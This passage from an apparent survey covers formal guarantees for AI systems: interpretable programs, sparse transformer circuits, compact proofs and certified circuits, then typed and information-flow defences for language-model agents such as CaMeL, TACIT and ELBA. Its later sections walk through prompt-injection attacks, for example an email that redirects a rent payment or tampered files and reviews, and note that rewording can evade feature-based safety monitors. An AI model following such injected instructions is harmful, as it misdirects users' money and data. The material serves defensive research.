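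Another reply is that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets people examine them. The seL4 project supports this point, since its defects have appeared in the parts its published assumptions cover. But seL4's list of assumptions is short and concerns hardware and software that engineers designed. A comparable list for an AI system that deals with the public would be enormous, and nobody would know whether it was complete.

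AI models can now write the proofs, which makes that part of the proposal much more realistic. But no checker can confirm that a world model or a specification is right. The approach therefore looks promising for machines with well-understood physics and for software, where the code largely defines the world. It is much less convincing as a way to guarantee that a general-purpose AI system causes no harm.

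### Tasks that suit small programs

Small programs work best when a few meaningful numbers describe the situation and a few good actions already exist, as in factory scheduling. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) trains programs to choose among five traditional rules for deciding which job a machine should do next, such as taking the shortest one. They choose based on five numbers, including the share of machines that are free. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, their schedules were on average 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1% for a neural network that chose among the same rules.

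The researchers trained the programs and this network separately for each problem, with the same number of practice runs. On many of the smaller problems, networks that built the whole schedule themselves did better. But every rule produces a valid schedule, so a poor choice by the program only makes the schedule longer. A factory may well prefer a program its staff can read and edit to a slightly shorter schedule.

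Programs and decision trees are a poor fit for tasks that begin with images or language. VIPER's Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, and PIRL's programs received sensor readings. A camera-based system needs a neural network to extract such numbers, and a proof about the tree doesn't cover the network's mistakes. Long tasks that need memory or repetition are also difficult for the programs DiPRL produces, which contain `if` statements but no loops.

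Writing a controller as a program also helps less as the program gets larger, and more complicated behaviour requires a larger program. Each of the drones' trees had about 1,800 comparisons, which a model checker can handle but hardly anyone would read.

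## Transformers trained with few connections

Language is too complicated for a decision tree or a short program to model, so a proof about a language model has to deal with the network itself. Large software proofs are manageable because tools such as Dafny can check each part of a program against its own contract. An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has no parts for which such contracts could be written.

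### Why neurons have no specification of their own

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each place in the list is called a channel. Each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. First, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a group of neurons does a calculation on each token separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

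In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every channel. Most neurons also do several unrelated jobs. The usual explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this sharing in a small model trained on children's stories. They trained a network in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. Each neuron tended to respond to one recognisable thing, such as loud noises or the moral of a story. They then trained a smaller, ordinary layer to do the same calculation, and each neuron in that layer mixed the jobs of about 150 of the original neurons. A contract for one of these mixed neurons would have to describe its part in each of about 150 jobs.

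Neurons may also be the wrong parts to look at. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes a way to separate two functions that share neurons, using a transformation that loses no information. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation in an ordinary model can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that breaks a layer's activity into recognisable features.

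### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent the sharing from the start. At OpenAI they trained transformers on Python code with a rule that most weights must be zero:

1. An ordinary training step adjusts the weights.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the largest weights, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero.
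3. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls gradually during training. In the sparsest models it ends at about one weight in 1,000.

Each neuron is left with few enough connections that a person can list them. This list is rather like the `modifies` clause of a Dafny method, since the neuron cannot directly affect anything outside the list.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do it. Their search gives every node (a neuron, or a point where the network reads or writes a channel) a switch. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. The search adjusts the switches to reduce both the errors and the number of nodes that are on. It aims for a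 loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code with the same loss. Gao and colleagues also switched off the circuit for a task and left everything else on. Performance collapsed, so the rest of the network could not do the task without the circuit.

### A circuit that closes a string

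A string in Python can begin with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same one. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
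3. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

One could write a contract for this circuit. But its two neurons and the attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is high enough for two. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, which is less than a single bracket gives in a short list. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Long lists also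 made ordinary models of similar ability fail. Gao and colleagues could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Tests on short lists alone would have missed both errors.

### Cost and later work

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If the total size stays the same, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. One of them calls the computation needed for training "a terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

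They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, by training the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' channels. When they changed the sparse model's internal representation of the quotation mark type and translated that change into the ordinary model's channels, the ordinary model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

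Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new model altogether. They approximate each weight matrix W of a finished network by a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model from 2019, they replaced all 48 matrices in the attention and neuron layers, but had to retrain the remaining numbers because the approximation errors built up. Circuits found this way are circuits in the approximation, which differs slightly from the original network.

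Limiting the number of active neurons, as Korznikov and colleagues did, seems to reduce a model's efficiency less than removing weights does. They estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only 2.3 times as wide for the same loss. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce a prediction, and the median for their examples was 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prediction for one sentence, and the limit on active neurons does not apply to attention.

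Even in a sparse model, most non-zero weights are hard to explain briefly. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule to describe those places, and the rule counted only if it also worked on new text. They found such rules for 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from the OpenAI model and 9.6% from another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% from two ordinary models.

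### Training functions into separate modules

Other methods encourage a network to divide its work between larger modules. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) adds training goals that push each input to use only a few modules and different inputs to use different ones. The modules then specialise in categories such as dogs or vehicles. They specialise even if all of them run during training, but they then come to depend on each other. Running only a few at a time produces modules that also work alone. This matters for proof because a module that works only with the others cannot have its own contract.

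*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that adding a certain kind of noise, or an equivalent penalty on the weights, leads networks to find modular solutions to modular problems. With little training data, these networks also did much better than fully connected ones on unfamiliar inputs. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), a method called brain-inspired modular training makes networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but researchers have shown this only on small tasks. None of these methods guarantees what a module will do, so somebody has to work that out after training.

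### A readable circuit can be wrong

A circuit that people can read may still misdescribe the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned this rule.

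The search can also find the wrong rule for a real task. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the last word has to match the gender of the first name. In all the examples Drori used for the search, the two names had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name gave the same answers. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Many of the circuits used the opposite of the second name's gender instead, and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

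Drori blames the circuit search rather than the sparse training. He set nodes outside a circuit to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Either choice tests the circuit with only one setting of those nodes, while a proof has to allow for every value they could take.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made a first attempt to use an understanding of how a model works to prove a guarantee about its performance. Their transformers perform the same task as `largest` on four integers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no neurons and about 8,300 weights.

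The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 60 and 50, nearly all the attention goes to 60. If they are 60 and 59, about 77% goes to 60, which is usually still enough for a correct answer. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

The guarantee is a lower limit on this accuracy over all 64^4 (about 17 million) inputs. Unlike the proof of the C function, which covers every input, it does not guarantee a correct output for any particular input. Each proof consists of a general theorem and a calculation. The theorem is that the calculation never gives a number above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The calculation gives the limit for one network, and the length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

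Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points and tried 102 proof strategies on each. One strategy runs the network on every input. Another uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. It can show that the network is right on [12, 60, 35, 7] by checking only inputs that end in 7, contain 60 and use at most one other number from the list. The other 100 strategies use more of the mechanism, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

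| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with simpler bounds on sums | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they bound a sum whose terms share a variable. The simpler method minimises each term separately, so it loses accuracy in the same way as interval bounds. Before minimising, Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the part of the second term that depends only on the shared variable into the first term. They knew where this would help because they understood which parts of the network vary and which hardly vary.

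The researchers measured understanding by counting how many numbers a proof has to take from the network as unexplained facts. The count is about 2^30 for running the network on every input, 2^14 for the second strategy and 2^13 for the third. So proofs that explain more tend to be shorter, but they also tend to prove less because the explanation is never exact. Among proofs of the same length, the limits were usually better for networks that followed the described mechanism more closely.

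The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain. It looks like noise, and a proof has to assume it does as much harm as possible. A hundred random errors of 0.01 usually add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately and multiplied the results, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case, which would not be proofs.

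Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with a layer of neurons, which the first study left out. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of the same network, and its own explanation gave shorter proofs of better limits. Proofs can therefore be used to grade explanations, which is useful even if nobody needs the guarantee. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people have so far done by hand. AI models may now be able to do much of this work, but they cannot reduce an accumulated worst-case error without finding an explanation for it.

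### Circuits with a certificate

A verifier can instead prove that a circuit behaves like the network it came from. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and a copy of its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the outputs of the two never differ by more than a set limit, for any picture within a small distance of the given ones. The search for a circuit removes a node only if this proof still succeeds without it.

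On small image classifiers, the method was compared with the usual search, which checks only sample pictures. Every certified circuit stayed within the limit for all the nearby pictures, and the second column shows how many of the circuits from the usual search did.

| Pictures | Usual circuits within the limit | Average size, usual and certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
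| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, but the usual search takes less than a second. In a separate experiment, the verifier let the nodes outside the circuit take any values that nearby pictures could produce. This addresses the problem of testing a circuit with only one setting of those nodes.

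Hadad and colleagues also show that "smallest circuit" can mean several things. Suppose one part of a network computes y and two other parts each compute x. The network outputs the exclusive or of the three, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x cancel, so the output is y. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so it looks minimal, but removing both copies of x leaves a circuit that works.

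The certificates guarantee that the circuit and the network agree near the chosen pictures, but not that either gives the right answer or that a person can understand the circuit.

### Certificates for transformer blocks

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) produces certificates for the blocks of real language models. Each block consists of an attention step and a layer of neurons. The method records what a block does on some prompts, builds a substitute for it and measures how much the two differ. Another program can rerun the measurements and confirm that nobody has altered the files.

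These certificates are much weaker than the name suggests. In the experiments, the substitute is a copy of the block with the same weights, so it doesn't show how the block works. The larger set of prompts for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, contained ten short texts totalling 251 tokens. Andric acknowledges that a certificate is a repeatable test on those texts.

The project also includes a theorem, proved in Lean, about how errors spread. Suppose the substitute for block i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every input, and block j magnifies differences by at most Lⱼ, its Lipschitz constant. With blocks numbered from 0 to n − 1, the outputs of the two models then differ by at most

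Σᵢ εᵢ × Lᵢ₊₁ × Lᵢ₊₂ × … × Lₙ₋₁

The theorem is correct, but nobody has shown that its assumptions hold for TinyLlama on all inputs. Even if they did, the limit would be too large to be useful. Andric's estimates of the constant L for five of the 22 blocks range from 160,000 to 600,000. If L were 100,000 for every block, the limit would allow an error in the first block to grow by a factor of 10^105. The largest difference in the experiments was about 2. LipNeXt avoids this growth because each of its layers has a constant of 1, but it has no attention.

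### The formal critique

Most explanations of large models rely on a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, whose features people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how unstable these explanations can be. In one example, the strongest features of a sentence concerned growing a pathogen, but after a small rewording that kept the meaning, they concerned workplace culture. A safety monitor that used these features would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

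The tests covered five families of models. When another language model rephrased a sentence, only about two to eleven of the 20 strongest features remained in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. The stand-ins are not the only possible cause, because the model itself may process the two versions differently. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases.

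Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier to compare the stand-in directly with the part of the model it describes. For one layer and one sentence, the verifier proves a limit δ on how much any channel can differ anywhere in a region around the sentence. For GPT-2, the proven limits are larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual differences there, so the increase is not due only to the verifier's overestimation. Retraining one stand-in to make it easier to verify reduced the limit by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

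The proofs cover one layer at a time, mainly in GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff built each region from the activity that sample rewordings produced, so another rewording could produce activity outside it. A proof for the whole model would have to show that, for every input in one block's region, the block's output falls within the next block's region. For the GPT-2 layer they studied most closely, the region they could verify was still about five times too small.

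*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related problem with another popular stand-in. In a small logical network whose mechanism the researchers knew, the stand-in replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of separate one-step rules. Its outputs were still right, so a limit on the difference in outputs would not reveal that it misrepresented how the network produced them.

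### How far this is from models in use

No language model in use has a guarantee of this kind. The compact proofs cover networks with a few thousand weights, the certified circuits come from small image classifiers, and the formal results on real language models concern single layers, for inputs close to particular sentences. Larger computers alone will not extend these results to full language models, because worst-case errors grow with every layer. Ladner and Althoff suggest designing language models for verification from the start. LipNeXt shows that this can work for images, though with a considerable loss of accuracy, but nobody has a comparable design for language.

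Some behaviours also lack a specification. An understood circuit for closing a string or finding the largest number could have a contract, because those tasks have exact definitions. Refusing a dangerous request has no exact definition, so a certified circuit for refusal would show only which parts of the model produce its decisions, including the wrong ones.

Sparse training is more likely to be useful as a source of evidence. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model to match a leading one only on a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take far less computation than explaining the whole model. If the resulting circuit revealed a weakness, as the bracket circuit did, developers could test for it in the original model. If it revealed none, the result would be harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,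 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research. Drori's nonsense circuit shows how easily a search can produce a convincing explanation of something the model does not do.

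## Language-model agents inside a typed program

We can prove limits on what a language model's bad decisions can do, though nobody can yet prove that its decisions will be good. The model only produces text, and in an agent, a surrounding program turns that text into actions by calling tools, which are functions that read email, send money or run code. A proof about the surrounding program holds whatever the model writes, just as the guard that stops a car from hitting an obstacle works with any controller.

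### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in data that an agent reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. Suppose someone asks an agent to read their email and pay the rent. An attacker writes in one email that the landlord has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The model receives the request and the email as a single text, and may send the rent to the attacker.

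Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and they also filter the text that reaches the models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these defences rely on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee. In its tests of agents without further protection, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. But a model that resists one set of attacks may fail against another. In a large public competition, people found successful attacks on every leading model they tried.

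Limiting which files and websites the agent can use does not solve the problem, because paying the rent requires access to both the email and the bank. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that data passing from one step to the next can cause harm even when every step is permitted. Several research groups have therefore built systems that track information flow, meaning where each value came from and where it may go.

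### CaMeL

The best known of these systems is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on a 2023 design by the software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, according to TechSpot. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reported seeing "alarmingly little progress" on the problem until then. CaMeL has three parts:

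- **A planning model** reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
- **A quarantined model** reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it. It has no access to tools.
- **An interpreter** runs the program, calls the tools and keeps a label on every value. The label lists the value's sources and the people who may read it.

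Suppose the user writes, "Pay my rent. The amount and account number are in the landlord's latest email." The planning model could write this program:

```python
email = get_latest_email(sender="landlord@example.com")
bill = ask_quarantined_model(
    f"Find the amount and account number in: {email}", Bill)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

If the email also asks the agent to forward all the user's messages to a stranger, the agent does not forward them, because the program has no line that forwards messages and the email cannot add one. But a false email could still change the account number in `bill`. To guard against this, the interpreter labels `email` as untrusted, and `bill` inherits the label because the program computed it from `email`. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff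 and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from untrusted data. Under this rule, the interpreter stops the payment or asks the user to confirm it.

If the user had put the amount and account number in the request, the planning model would have copied them into the program. Their source would then be the user, and the rent would go to the right account whatever the email contained.

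Separating the plan from the data stops many attacks even without the labels. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, sorted 144 pairs, each a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the task would not normally contain. In the other 47, the plan already includes the action the attacker needs, so the defence depends on the labels and policies.

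### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 tasks in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. Odersky and colleagues repeat the figures from CaMeL's own evaluation. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one attack in 963 succeeded, and the agent's task completion rate ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in office work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed about half the tasks in three areas but only 1.4% in travel.

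CaMeL loses some tasks because it plans before reading any tool results. If a result shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent can take it, while CaMeL can only follow the program it already has. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, with all policies switched off. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to be better at anticipating what a plan will need.

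Policies can reduce task completion even more. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks without policies, it completed 67% of them with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. Adding policies lowered completion to 37.5% with both models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other defences, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The loss is partly intentional. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that deliberately trades agents' ability to solve arbitrary tasks for security.

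### Several agents

In some systems, a coordinating agent hands parts of a task to other agents, such as one for email and one for payments. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. The payments agent treats a message from the coordinating agent as its user's request, so it also treats any email text in that message as trusted.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, divides every message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables:

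```python
payments_agent(
    message="Pay the bill in the variable 'bill'.",
    variables={"bill": bill})
```

The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they pass between agents. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

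Both versions need an exact description of every tool's output before the agent starts. To write `transactions[0].amount` in a plan, the planning model must already have been told that the tool returns a list whose entries have an `amount` field. An ordinary agent can call the tool and read the result. The benchmarks' tool descriptions left out this information, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added it, as CaMeL's developers had done, and they consider this a modest task that developers do only once for each set of tools.

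Untrusted data cannot add an action to the plan, though it can still affect which branch of an existing `if` statement the program takes. This guarantee covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each one takes instructions from a single other agent.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so a plan may do half its work before the interpreter stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that translates the plan into a finite set of states. A model checker then examines every path through them before the agent calls any tool. In their notation, the rule about payments looks like this:

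AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that may come from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks the rule, the model checker produces a counterexample, which the planning model uses to revise the plan.

This method can also enforce requirements about a whole run, which CaMeL's policies cannot easily express. For example, it can require an agent that opens a security ticket to eventually resolve it or pass it on. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo and could check 22 of them completely in advance. The other six depend on facts available only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. The model checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

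### Permission tokens in Scala

A compiler can make similar checks if the agent writes its programs in a suitable language. Odersky and colleagues use Scala 3, a general-purpose language, in their system TACIT, which controls actions with permission tokens (known as capabilities in the security literature). A permission token is an unforgeable value that a program must hold to perform an action. For example, a program cannot send anything over the network without a network token.

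Scala's types record which tokens a function can use. A function of type `String -> Int` takes a text, returns a number and can use no tokens at all. If it can also use a token called `site`, its type is `String ->{site} Int`. TACIT uses this difference to protect secrets:

```scala
val statement: Classified[String] = readClassified("statement.txt")

statement.map(text => text.length)          // accepted
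statement.map(text =>
  { site.post(text); text.length })         // does not compile
```

The method `map` applies a function to the secret text, but accepts only functions that use no tokens. The result is also secret. If the agent prints the length of the bank statement, the user sees the number on screen, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. A separate model that the user trusts can summarise secret documents, and the summaries stay secret.

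A token can also expire at the end of a block of code. If a program receives access to a folder for one block, the compiler rejects any code that would keep the token afterwards, much as Rust rejects a reference that outlives its value.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with two models on a project that contained secret files. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injections, and added 11 requests that asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. With the secrets in the `Classified` type, neither model leaked any in its 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The protection did not reduce the number of completed tasks.

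Writing Scala also had little effect on general performance. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with typed programs than with ordinary tool calls. On a benchmark of software repairs, MiniMax M2.5 scored 1.6 points lower. These tests show that models can write the typed code, but not how much a strict policy would reduce performance, because the agents were free to use the tools their tasks required.

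The trusted base includes the Scala compiler, the system that runs the compiled code, TACIT's library of about 1,000 lines and the model that reads secrets. The feature that tracks tokens is still experimental. Researchers have machine-checked proofs that its core type rules are sound, but they do not yet have such proofs that the restricted language TACIT uses provides every guarantee it should.

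### Effect types in Haskell

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use Haskell, where types already show whether a program can affect the outside world. In their system, ELBA, the developer chooses the type of program the agent must write. If that type is `Int`, the program can only calculate a number. For other tasks, the developer defines a new effect type that permits only certain actions. A library for payments could offer these two:

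```haskell
savedPayee :: Name -> PayIO (Trusted Account)
sendMoney  :: Trusted Account -> Amount -> PayIO ()
```

The library hides the function that creates a `Trusted` value, so the agent can't turn an account number from an email into a `Trusted Account`. It has to choose from the payees the user has saved. An injected instruction could still make it choose the wrong payee.

Zhou and colleagues tested a similar design for bibliographies, where the agent could write only entries it had fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

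They also proved a general theorem. If Haskell's type system guarantees some property of every program it accepts, the property still holds when agents write parts of the program while it runs, provided the type checker accepts each new part before that part runs. The proof makes no assumptions about the quality of the model's code.

Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets an agent read data and then decide what to do next. To make this safe, Zhou and colleagues used an existing Haskell library called LIO, which tracks information flow while the program runs. When an agent reads untrusted data, it loses the right to perform actions that require trusted data. They compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, without attacks:

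| Model | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies | ELBA without policies | ELBA with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

When both systems enforce policies, ELBA completes more tasks than CaMeL, but it still fails more than a third of the tasks it can complete without them. It also takes about three times as long as CaMeL. The two systems enforce different policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their designs.

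All four models resisted every attack in this part of AgentDojo even without policies, so the benchmark could not show whether the policies worked. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case, a model that always obeys the injected text. Between 15% and 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded in 2,940 runs with them. The benchmark had counted 29 of those runs as successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed them and concluded that they had been misclassified.

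### The LLMbda calculus

A guarantee about information flow depends on correctly tracking which values depend on which others. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some kinds of dependency. They designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, and proved in Lean that its tracking is sound.

Every value in the language has a label, which can mark it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. Each step of a program passes the labels on to its results. The conversation with the model has a label too, so if an untrusted email enters the conversation, everything the model writes afterwards is labelled untrusted. To avoid this, a program can query the model about the email in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. Developers can therefore build CaMeL's separation between two models out of ordinary instructions, or choose a different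 design.

The main theorem compares two runs of the same program whose inputs differ only in untrusted values, such as the text of an email. This difference does not affect the results that are not marked as untrusted, except possibly by changing whether the program finishes. The same holds for secret inputs and public results.

Models answer at random, so the theorem is about probabilities. If both runs always finish, every visible result must have the same probability in each. If a run can get stuck, the theorem requires that a single set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, is at least as large as those of both runs for every result. Suppose the possible results are "paid" and "not paid":

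- One email leads to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another to 0.5 and 0.4, with the program getting stuck the rest of the time. The theorem allows this, because 0.6 and 0.4 cover both runs and add up to 1.
- If the second email led to 0.5 and 0.5, covering both runs would take 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. The theorem rules this out.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes and the agent runs, and assumes nothing about what the model writes. It gives a guarantee about payments only if developers label each source of data correctly and make each sensitive tool check the labels of its inputs. All tools and data sources must also be part of the program, which is a simplification because real tools interact with the outside world. Another theorem shows that the interpreter follows the language's definition, assuming the model's answers are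 independent random draws from fixed probabilities.

Programs sometimes need to use untrusted data in a trusted way, and the language has an instruction called `endorse` for this. For example, an agent can have the model sort an email into one of four categories and endorse the category for use in a reply. The sender can then influence which category the model picks, but can't insert any other text. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets. However, it removes the guarantee that the endorsed data is free of untrusted influence.

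An agent written in the language and using GPT-5.2 completed 75% of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks over three runs of each, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. The margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. Without `endorse`, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with a second model and from 65% to 54% with a third.

### Harm through permitted actions

Two of 1,296 attacks on this agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and an attacker had changed the file. The agent endorsed the contents and paid. Information-flow control can stop this attack by forbidding all payments based on files, but then the agent cannot do the user's task. It cannot distinguish a false bill from a real one, because both come from the same source.

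The policy can also be wrong. If a developer's rule for payments covers the recipient but not the amount, a false email can make the agent send the landlord ten times the rent, even though every label is correct and every proof holds. A developer could also mark an untrusted source as trusted, or give an agent a token for paying anyone when it only needs to pay the landlord.

These systems also do not ensure that the agent makes sensible decisions. Odersky and colleagues state that TACIT does not try to prevent wrong results. In one AgentDojo trial, the agent booked the hotel the user had asked for but quoted reviews in which an attacker had recommended a different hotel, and a user who believes those reviews may book the other hotel next time. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack, although the policy allows an agent to show public reviews to its user.

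TACIT also does not cover information leaked through timing, or what an outside program does once the agent has permission to start it. Asking the user to approve risky actions can help with some of these problems, but Odersky and colleagues warn that people tend to stop paying attention to such requests when they receive many of them.
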